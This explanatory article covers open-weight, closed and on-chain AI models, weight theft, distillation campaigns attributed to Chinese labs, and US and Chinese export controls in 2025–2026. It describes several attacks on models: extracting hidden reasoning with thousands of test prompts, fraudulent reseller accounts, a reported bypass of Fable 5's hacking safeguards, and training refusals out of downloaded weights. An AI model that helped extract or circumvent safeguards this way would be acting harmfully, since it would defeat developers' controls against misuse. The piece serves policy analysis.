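# Open, closed and on-chain AI models in the debate over theft and export controls

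## What open, closed and decentralised AI development mean

Developers of large AI models disagree about who should hold the finished models. Most American frontier companies, those with the most capable models of the day, keep their models on their own servers and sell access. Several Chinese companies and a few American ones publish models for anyone to download. A third group wants to train models on computers owned by many different people, using a blockchain to keep the accounts. The disagreement is some years old, but two events in the summer of 2026 drew governments much further into it. A US export order led to the worldwide shutdown of two American models, and a White House official accused a Chinese company of copying American models to build one it then published.

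### Weights, training and inference

A large language model consists of an architecture and a set of weights. The architecture specifies which numbers to multiply and add, and in what order. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers themselves, and the largest models have trillions of them. They start out random. During training, a computer feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold what the model has learned.

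Inference is the use of a model after training. The weights stay fixed while the computer processes a user's text and generates a reply one token at a time. Anyone who has the weights and the architecture has the working model and needs nothing more from its developer. Most people have neither. They send requests through an API, an interface that connects outside users and programs to a model on somebody else's machines, and receive only the reply. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, distinguishes open-weight from proprietary models on this basis, since a business can run an open-weight model on its own computers but can only send requests to a proprietary one.

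Copying a model's weights costs little, but running the model can be expensive. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China (2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary consumer hard drive. But a computer has to keep them in fast memory to answer questions at a useful speed. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, puts the cost of hardware for running the most capable open models at full capacity at millions of dollars. Many users therefore access open-weight models through a hosting company. For example, Z.ai, another Chinese developer, offers its models through Amazon's cloud, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). These users depend on a company's servers, as Anthropic's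 and OpenAI's customers do, but if one host turns them away, they can look for another with the same model or buy the hardware.

### Four arrangements that the debate runs together

"Open", "decentralised" and "on-chain" describe different things, though the first two sound like synonyms and the third like a stronger version of both. A developer can adopt each of the following without the others, except that full open source includes published weights.

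| Arrangement | What it settles | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Who can hold and run the finished model | What data went into it, and whether others could build it again |
| Full open source (weights, data and training code) | Whether others can inspect and repeat the training | Who can afford the computers to repeat it |
| Decentralised training | Whose machines did the work | Whether anybody may download the result |
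| Use of a blockchain | Where the records and payments are | Everything about the model itself |

The first two cause the most confusion because many writers call both "open source". The R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* defines open-source AI as AI that developers can freely access, modify and distribute, and gives Meta's Llama 2 as its leading example. It also reports critics' complaint that such releases are not fully open because they restrict access to the training data and limit commercial use. Official Chinese usage has the same ambiguity. Webster traces the phrase "open source and openness", which Xi Jinping used in a speech in July 2026, to a 2017 government plan written before large language models existed. The phrase now refers to open weights but still carries the older, wider meaning.

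Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue in *Unbundling AI Openness* that the confusion comes from a habit carried over from ordinary software. A single scale from closed to open works well enough for a conventional program, because it measures how much of the source code the owner shows. An AI model has several parts (they list data, model artifacts such as the weights, source code, documentation, metadata and infrastructure), and its developer can open each of them to a different degree. That seems right, and it matters in practice. Someone with only the weights can run the model and fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples), but cannot see what text the developer used or repeat the training to check a claim about it. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, publishes data and code along with the weights of its OLMo models, so outsiders with enough computing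 power can do all of this. Licences may add further limits, since, as Shivam points out, downloadable weights do not always come with an unrestricted right to modify or redistribute them.

Decentralised training uses machines that are in many places, have separate owners and are connected by the ordinary internet. Every large model trains on many chips at once, but normally one operator owns them and keeps them close together, connected by very fast cables. Some decentralised networks are permissionless, meaning anyone may join without an organiser's approval.

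A model's weights can be published without such a network, as Kimi K3's were. One company, Moonshot, designed the model, paid for the computing and decided to release it. Moonshot rents computing power to train its models and prefers providers outside China, according to a person with knowledge of its operations cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The same person estimated that the next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to around the middle of 2027 if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing. People who had downloaded Kimi K3 could keep it, but they would have no say over when a successor came or whether Moonshot published that model's weights.

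Pluralis Research, a company that develops methods for training over the internet, is working towards the reverse case, a model that is decentralised in its training but closed to anyone who wants a copy. In its design, each participant's machine holds only a slice of the model. The machines pass intermediate results to one another, and no participant ever receives the full set of weights. Outsiders would send requests to the network much as they now send them to a closed model's API, and nobody could download the model unless enough participants pooled their slices.

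Neither case requires a blockchain. The organiser of a training network could keep the list of participants on an ordinary server and pay them by bank transfer, or not pay them at all. A company could also train a model in its own data centre, keep the weights secret and put only the billing on-chain, by charging for access in tokens (here meaning tradable units that a blockchain network issues).

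### What a blockchain can do, and why the model stays off it

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers share, each keeping its own copy. At short intervals, the computers agree on the next batch of entries, called a block. Each block includes a fingerprint, a short number computed from the contents of the block before it. Changing an old entry would invalidate all the later fingerprints, so the other computers would reject the altered copy. Strangers can therefore rely on a common record without appointing one keeper.

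If the record shows who owns how many tokens, it can be used to make payments. It can also contain small programs called smart contracts, which all the computers run in the same way. A contract might hold a sum of money and release it to a given account once three other accounts confirm that a job is finished, so that no one person can quietly withhold the payment.

This reliability comes from repetition, which is a problem for AI. Each computer that checks the ledger redoes every calculation, so the calculations have to be small. Ethereum, the best-known blockchain that runs programs, measures them in a unit called gas. An addition uses three gas and a multiplication five. At the end of 2025, a block had room for 60 million gas, and a new block came every twelve seconds. A model with 70 billion weights, modest by present standards, needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight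 to produce a single token of text, such as a short word. That would use 560 billion gas, which would fill more than 9,000 blocks and take about 31 hours, not counting the gas needed to store the weights.

Other blockchains are faster, but any ledger whose keepers all repeat the work multiplies the total computation by the number of keepers. The problem is much worse for training. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per weight per token), training the same model on a trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A thousand keepers who each repeated the run would use about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in total to produce one model. There are also two smaller obstacles. Different makes of chip round their results slightly differently, while a ledger's keepers must agree exactly. And everyone who keeps a copy of a public ledger can read it, so weights stored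 there stay secret only if somebody encrypts them first.

On-chain AI projects therefore train their models off the chain, on ordinary machines that exchange updates over the internet. Short entries on the ledger record who took part, how validators (participants who score the work of others) rated them, how much each is owed, and perhaps a fingerprint of the finished weights. A downloader can use the fingerprint to check that a file is the one the project registered, but not to judge whether the model is any good. The ledger also doesn't show whether a validator scored honestly, and a smart contract will pay out on a false score just as it would on a true one.

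### The dispute in dates, January 2025 to December 2026

- 13 January 2025: The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, announced licence requirements for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models, starting at 10^26 operations of training. It exempted open-weight models, as BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) sets out.
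- 13 May 2025: Two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it, in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025).
- 12 June 2026: The US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled both for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).
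- 30 June 2026: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed Anthropic by letter that the two models no longer needed an export licence, Cybersecurity News (2026) reported. By the next day Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5, according to Bove (2026).
- 16 July 2026: Moonshot released Kimi K3 with open weights.
- 23 July 2026: Stan (2026), in *White House*, a report for The Next Web, relayed a White House official's accusation that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips and had distilled American models, that is, trained its own model on their outputs. Moonshot credited changes to its architecture and rejected the claim about distillation.
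- July 2026: Technology companies put their names to a joint letter in favour of open weights.
- September 2026: Anthropic attributed nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, among them Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, The Business Times reported.
- 16 October 2026: China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of models above certain thresholds. The draft leaves out access through APIs, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes. A duty to register exports of the listed technologies applied at once, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).
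- 17 November 2026: By this date Alibaba had brought out the newest version of its flagship Qwen series without the weights, Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported.
- 19 November 2026: A US rule took effect that restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. It also removed most of the January 2025 rule from the regulations, including the category for model weights, which had stayed on the books unenforced for eighteen months, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.
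- 1 December 2026: BIS issued guidance under which some data centres that already serve such customers need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).
- 3 December 2026: China's controls were still a proposal, in the description of the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). The consultation had run until 15 November.

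### Three questions to ask of any arrangement

Anyone with an internet connection and enough disk space can download an open-weight model and use its capabilities. To get the capabilities of a closed model, a rival must either steal its weights or distil it by training another model on its answers, and the distilled model may fall short of the original.

Closed, open and decentralised models differ in who can switch them off. Anthropic received the order of 12 June at 5:21 pm Washington time and announced the shutdown the same day. Moonshot could not shut down the copies of Kimi K3 already on other people's machines, even if it were ordered to. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from the fact that developers lose control of a model once they publish it. A government can still put pressure on the companies that host the model,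 or restrict the supply of chips for the next one. When a model exists only in slices across a network, whether it can be switched off depends on who owns the machines and how many of them would have to stop.

Open, closed and decentralised models also differ in how easily misuse can be prevented. The developer of a hosted model can train it to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and watch for abuse. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, partly to study attempts to get round these safeguards. Someone who has downloaded the weights can train the refusals away, and the developer never sees their requests. For a network that anyone may join, it is not obvious who would run the filters or have the authority to change them.

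## How a closed model's abilities are taken

The two ways to take a closed model's abilities are stealing its weights and distillation, which means training a new model on its replies. Stealing the weights yields more, because the thief gets the model itself. But the accusations that American companies and officials made against Chinese developers in 2026 concern distillation.

### Stealing the weights

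Copies of a model's weights exist in several places. During training, the computers save the weights to storage at intervals in case something fails. Each group of servers that answers customers needs a full copy in memory, and some of those servers belong to cloud companies. Encryption helps protect the stored files, but the chips still have to use the decrypted weights. A thief therefore has to gain access to one of these machines, or to a person or account with permission to read the files, and then get a very large file out unnoticed. Kimi K3's weights, for example, take up 2.8 terabytes. Sending that much over a connection of one gigabit per second takes a little more than six hours. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the transfer takes 26 days, which gives security staff much longer to spot it.

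The usual reference on the subject is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, an American research institute. It lists 38 ways to attack. *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says these fall into nine categories, including running unauthorised code on the developer's machines and using someone's existing credentials. The report also sorts attackers by their resources. They range from opportunistic criminals after money to well-funded state operations, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, describe what a developer would need to withstand progressively stronger attackers.

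It is hard for outsiders to judge which level of this scale developers have reached, partly because a company that described its defences in detail would be helping attackers. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extended the scale to the know-how behind a model, meaning its training methods and design choices. RAND said the measures at the lower levels are close to good industry practice, which most frontier developers "might already be implementing". That statement is tentative, and it gives no assurance about the upper levels, which are meant to defend against state-backed attackers.

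Know-how, unlike a model's weights, is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation. Someone who steals the weights has the current model but may not know how to build the next one. Stealing the know-how would help with that, but the thief would still have to pay for the computing.

None of the accusations discussed below involves copying a frontier model's weights. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions the 2024 indictment of a former Google engineer, but that case concerned AI trade secrets he allegedly shared with two Chinese companies. Weights have leaked before. In 2023, someone put Meta's first Llama model online after Meta had shared it with selected researchers. The lack of a public case of frontier theft is weak evidence that none has happened, since a thief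 would keep quiet and the victim might not know.

### Training on a model's answers

To distill a model, a laboratory first gathers a large set of prompts, such as programming problems or questions about a spreadsheet, chosen for the ability it wants to copy. It sends them to the stronger model, the teacher, and stores each reply with its prompt. It then discards the wrong or badly written replies, sometimes after asking the teacher to grade them. The remaining prompts and replies are training pairs, which the laboratory uses to train its own model, the student, to produce the reply when given the prompt.

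This last step is called supervised fine-tuning, and it works in the same way as ordinary training on text. For a prompt x and a teacher's reply made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the computer adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, having seen the prompt and the reply so far. If the student gave that token a probability of 50%, the token adds 0.69 to the loss. At 5% it adds 3.0, so the training pushes hardest where the student found the teacher's choice surprising.

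A developer distilling its own model can use a richer signal. It can see the probability q(v) that the teacher gave to every possible next token v, as well as the token the teacher picked, and can train the student to match all of them:

loss = Σₜ Σᵥ qₜ(v) log [qₜ(v) / pₜ(v)]

An outsider usually sees only the model's text, where each token is one draw from q, the model's probabilities for the next token. If the provider doesn't alter those probabilities before sampling, training a student model on the text pushes it in the same direction, on average, as training it on q itself, but the outsider needs many more replies to achieve the same result.

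The outsider also cannot see most of the model's reasoning. Recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, which shows the student model how to reach the answer. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds and writes about open models, argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that replies without the reasoning would be very hard to train on. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's Claude models now summarise their reasoning for the user. Copiers have tried to extract the full reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one laboratory that sent over twelve thousand test requests, each using a different technique to do this. Most failed, and the laboratory built a larger campaign on the ones that worked.

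Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Laboratories there generally buy access from resellers, who control many accounts under false identities, spread the requests among them and open new accounts when Anthropic closes old ones. Some laboratories don't need to query Claude because they buy transcripts of other users' conversations with it, and blocking the laboratories' accounts doesn't prevent this. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who got them from intermediaries that had logged their users' conversations with Claude.

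### What the student gains

Lambert thinks distillation helps most when a model moves into an area where it is weak. His example is a physics benchmark on which American laboratories are far ahead. Replies from a frontier model would give a lagging laboratory a starting point, but it would still have a great deal of work to do, including generating and filtering more data and then running extensive reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance, he expects copied replies to matter less over time.

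The student does not receive the teacher's architecture or weights. It also needs a strong base model of its own, because billions of tokens of replies do not replace pre-training, the long first stage on trillions of tokens that gives a model its general knowledge. Lambert reports that the teams behind the leading fully open training sets have struggled to make use of the strongest models, and that a smaller model is often a better teacher. If so, keeping copiers away from a company's newest model would protect less than one might expect.

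A copier may also use the teacher as a grader during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, of having Claude score answers in this way. Lambert doubts that this helped DeepSeek's models much, because the number of samples was very small.

Distillation mostly does not copy a model's safeguards. Filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers, outside the model, so a student cannot learn them from the model's replies. It could learn to refuse harmful requests if the training pairs included refusals, but a laboratory collecting useful answers has good reason to delete those. Anthropic also claims that distillation can increase a student's dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little on either subject. It attributes this to general reasoning, which the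 student can apply to any subject. That is plausible, but Anthropic refers to its own research without giving figures.

### The accusations and the counts

Anthropic made its first detailed accusation in February 2026, against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On 10 June it wrote to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the chair and ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee, about people affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen. According to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, the letter alleged more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. In September the company published much larger figures.

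| Developer | February post | June letter | September report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | 28.8 million | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | | No count |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | | | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | | | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

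The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so they should not be added together.

All these numbers come from Anthropic's own records. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories named in its February post from network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, matching observations by other companies. In Moonshot's case, it says, the data matched the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't check any of this, so *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, an American policy group that is also worried about the copying, calls the counts allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and its February post cites the campaigns as a reason to keep export controls on chips. But only a model's provider and its hosts have the logs, so the first evidence of distillation will nearly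 always come from an interested party.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the June letter. SCSP notes that the company has denied a separate allegation about the supply of chips.

In September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop reported that the agencies regard distillation as a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI.

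The June figures also show why the copying is hard to stop. Spread evenly over 25,000 accounts and 45 days, 28.8 million exchanges come to about 26 per account per day. A busy but ordinary customer might send that many, so a limit on each account would catch little. Anthropic instead looks for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of near-identical prompts that all draw on one narrow ability.

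### How much text 28.8 million exchanges provide

If each exchange contains 2,000 tokens of useful text, 28.8 million exchanges contain about 58 billion tokens. That is 0.3% of the 20 trillion tokens a large model might see in pre-training, so the exchanges would hardly matter as a source of general knowledge.

Lambert puts a typical fine-tuning set at around one million prompts with good replies, or about two billion tokens at the same length per exchange. The campaign described in the letter would have supplied almost thirty such sets.

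The figure of 200 tokens per exchange is a guess, and probably too high. At that length, the Alibaba exchanges alone would contain nearly six billion tokens, while the US agencies spoke of "billions of tokens" from six companies over more than two years. An exchange also doesn't always yield a training pair. Alibaba used Claude for ordinary engineering work on its training systems too, according to Anthropic, and most of Zhipu's exchanges were used to clean up replies it had already collected. Even so, a laboratory could discard 19 of every 20 exchanges and still have more than a full fine-tuning set.

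### Kimi K3 and the calendar

Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and promised to release its weights on 27 July, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology* quotes him as describing an internal platform that let Moonshot switch quickly between ways of accessing American models.

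Moonshot rejected the distillation claim and credited its architecture, Stan reported. China's Commerce Ministry also denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that outside researchers pointed to a lack of evidence.

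The dates limit how much Moonshot could have collected from Fable 5. The public could use the model for about four days in June, from the 9th until Anthropic shut it down on the 12th under the US order, and for about fifteen days in July, from the 1st until K3 appeared. Moonshot's 23 million exchanges with Claude between May and July average 250,000 a day. At that rate, it could have collected a million replies from Fable in June, about enough for one fine-tuning set. It would have had to start almost at once, but that is possible. Anthropic says MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

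Using the replies would have been harder. Pre-training a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes months, so Moonshot must have finished that stage, or nearly finished it, before Fable was released to the public. Moonshot had 34 days to filter any replies collected by 12 June, fine-tune the model on them, run the reinforcement learning and test the result. It had at most fifteen days to do the same with replies collected in July. Moonshot therefore had time for a late round of fine-tuning on Fable's answers, but not enough for Fable to be the main source of K3's abilities. Lambert concludes from the timing that training on Fable 5's replies probably had no effect on K3, though it could help later models.

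Anthropic's September report gives Kratsios's specific claim little support. In it, Anthropic accuses Moonshot of distilling Claude on a large scale, but says the campaigns targeted the Opus models, an older and weaker line than Fable. Anthropic names Fable as a target in only one distillation case, Zhipu's, and Zhipu gave up on Fable because the model's safeguards interfered. The government may have intelligence that Anthropic did not publish, but on the public evidence it is much more plausible that K3 learned from Opus than from Fable.

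K3's own answers are further evidence. Shortly after the launch, people circulated a screenshot in which it introduced itself as Claude. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then published a statistical analysis in which K3 did the same in a significant share of its answers. Lambert explains that this can happen because a student model trained to predict a teacher's tokens also learns the phrases the teacher uses often, including its name. However, the name doesn't identify which Claude model the text came from or show whether Moonshot collected it deliberately. Conversations with Claude are all over the internet, and any new model may be trained on some of them in pre-training.

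Another possible explanation is that some of the answers signed "Claude" came from Claude. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot of secretly passing some customers' requests to Claude and returning the replies as Kimi's. It counted almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period. This could explain the answers only if Moonshot was doing it when K3 launched. Researchers could settle this part of the question once they had the weights, because a copy on their own machines can't forward anything to Anthropic.

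Moonshot's defence of its architecture has some support. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, which Moonshot released the year before. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, up from 48 billion, and one new component, which also appears in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Nobody can learn an architecture by collecting a model's replies, so this part of K3 did not come from Claude. But Moonshot could still have fine-tuned K3 on Claude's replies, because the architecture does not show where the training data came from.

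### How much of China's progress distillation explains

Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, argues that many people in Washington overrate distillation. He accepts that it helps Chinese laboratories get reasoning started in their models. But he attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and he regards Moonshot's work on getting many agents to cooperate as the company's own. In his view, stopping the copying would slow Chinese progress but not end it. He objects to the fraud the companies use to get access, not to distillation itself, which nearly every AI developer uses.

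SCSP's paper is closer to this view than its title suggests. It acknowledges real Chinese engineering gains and says that benchmark scores cannot separate them from the effects of distillation. Its main chart compares the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 tests. The gap shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158.

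These figures fit the view that distillation was not the main cause of the narrowing at least as well as the view that it was. Most of the narrowing happened before January 2025, while the largest campaigns that Anthropic has counted date from the spring and summer of 2026. If copying were the main cause, one would expect the gap to have closed fastest when the copying was heaviest. This inference is uncertain, however, because the US agencies date the extraction back to 2024, when Anthropic published no counts, and because the gap narrowed again in 2026 as the known campaigns grew.

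A better test would be to train the same student twice, with the harvested replies and without them, and compare the results. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it doesn't say how large the gains were. Chinese laboratories could run the comparison on their actual models but have no reason to publish it. For now, Fedasiuk's position seems more defensible. Distillation probably saves a capable laboratory time and money, especially in areas where it is behind, but a laboratory without a strong base model and its own reinforcement learning would get much less from it.

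### When the developer publishes the weights

Once Moonshot put K3's weights online, nobody had a reason to break into its servers for them. RAND's security levels do not apply to a file that anyone may download. During the eleven days between K3's launch and the promised release of its weights, a thief would have gained only an early copy. Moonshot still has other secrets worth stealing, such as its training data, its methods and the weights of models it has not released.

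Distillation is also simpler for someone with a model's weights, who can read its full probabilities for every token and its complete reasoning, with no provider able to notice or close an account. Lambert suggests that open models may be easier to distil from for this kind of reason. If K3 did learn from Claude, what it learned is now available to people who never sent Claude a request.

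## How export controls treat hosted models, secret weights and published weights

American export law developed around things that cross a border, such as machine tools, disks and drawings. It works reasonably well for model weights sent abroad as a file, but it is much harder to apply to a model that stays on a server in the United States while foreigners send it questions. It does not cover published weights.

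### Items, licences and releases

BIS administers the main rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. They cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item. BIS keeps a list of items that need a licence for some or all destinations, and gives each entry a classification number. An item that isn't on the list can still need a licence, for example if it is going to a foreign military-intelligence agency. BIS can also send a company a private notice, called an is-informed letter, saying that it now needs a licence for a specified export.

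If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the EAR treat the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, an American laboratory that gave controlled design files to an Indian engineer on a temporary visa would have made a "deemed export" to India, even if the engineer never left the country. Lawful permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons.

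Section 734.7 of the EAR excludes published material, meaning material the public can get without restrictions on sharing it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects this exclusion with the First Amendment's protection of free access to information.

### Secret weights and the January 2025 rule

In January 2025 the Biden administration put model weights on the control list under a new entry, 4E091. The entry covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which *The Open Weight Paradox* puts at roughly double the figure for the most advanced models of the time. A model that uses a trillion weights for each token would reach that threshold after about 17 trillion tokens of training, using the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. The developer of a model above the threshold would have needed a licence to copy its weights to a customer's data centre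 abroad, for example. The entry did not cover foreign customers who only sent prompts to the model.

4E091 also did not apply to weights that were "published" in the sense of section 734.7. A developer might therefore have needed a licence to share its weights with one laboratory in Brazil, but not to release them to the whole world. *The Open Weight Paradox* concludes that the exemptions made the rule largely symbolic. That seems too harsh, because the rule covered the models that American companies were keeping secret, and those companies had strong commercial reasons not to escape it by publishing.

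The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". The entry stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until November 2026. Export law can still apply to secret weights without it. According to the Harvard essay, access to weights is probably a release of technology. Commerce could also use an is-informed letter to try to stop a developer from sending weights to a worrying buyer. In June 2026 the department used such a letter for a much less familiar purpose.

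### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 is a version of Mythos 5 with safeguards meant to keep users away from the underlying model's hacking abilities. Anthropic made Fable available to the public on 9 June 2026. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) says that a researcher at Amazon found a way around the safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration. The reported worry was that users could get the model to find unknown flaws in software and write working code to exploit them.

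On Friday 12 June Commerce Secretary Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter. It required a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of either model to a foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, and blocking foreign network addresses would have missed foreigners in the United States, such as a French student in Boston. The company switched both models off for everyone that evening. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

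Anthropic said the letter did not explain the security concern, though officials had told the company about the bypass. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company considered the bypass narrow because it unlocked the hacking abilities in one specific instance and left the other safeguards working. The company also believed the same method would get similar results from other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Commerce had not restricted. Anthropic argued that frontier companies could hardly release anything new if the government applied this standard to everyone.

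The government gave the public much less information. Its letter did not identify the military-intelligence uses it was supposed to prevent. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) nevertheless finds some factual basis for the concern in what was publicly known about the models' offensive abilities. Anthropic could have been right that the bypass was narrow, and the government could also have been right that the underlying model was dangerous in the wrong hands. Some observers suspected a political motive, since President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after a contract dispute with the Pentagon. Others replied that Anthropic itself had been advertising the danger.

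The letter cited two legal provisions. A section of the 2018 Act lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second provision is a poor fit for the order, which also covered civilians in countries such as Canada. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. The first provision is broader, but it doesn't settle whether letting somebody use a hosted model is an export.

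Commerce began easing the controls after two weeks. A second letter, on 26 June, allowed a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. It did not mention Fable. On 30 June the department ended the controls on both models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Fable came back the next day with additional safeguards. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions and that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

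In the meantime, Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, had sued the US government on 23 June in the federal court in Washington, DC, in *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable and needed it to build and run its product. It also claimed that the order exceeded the government's statutory powers, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports, and asked the judge to set the order aside. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the suit ended without a ruling on whether the order was lawful.

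### Is a model's reply an export?

The Harvard essay argues that letting someone use a hosted model such as Fable is not a release, and therefore not a deemed export, because the user never sees the weights, architecture or source code. It relies partly on BIS's explanation of a 2016 rule, under which briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is "theoretical or potential access" to technology.

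BIS had also addressed remote use in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which Mayer Brown cites and which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. In them, BIS said that using cloud software was not an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, since Congress sometimes legislates only to remove doubt.

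The essay draws an analogy with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer translates it into object code, which computers can run but people can barely understand. Giving controlled source code to a foreign national in the United States is a deemed export, but giving them object code is not, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to something like the source. The essay argues that if laborious reverse engineering does not turn object code into a release, the possibility of distillation should not turn a model's replies into one.

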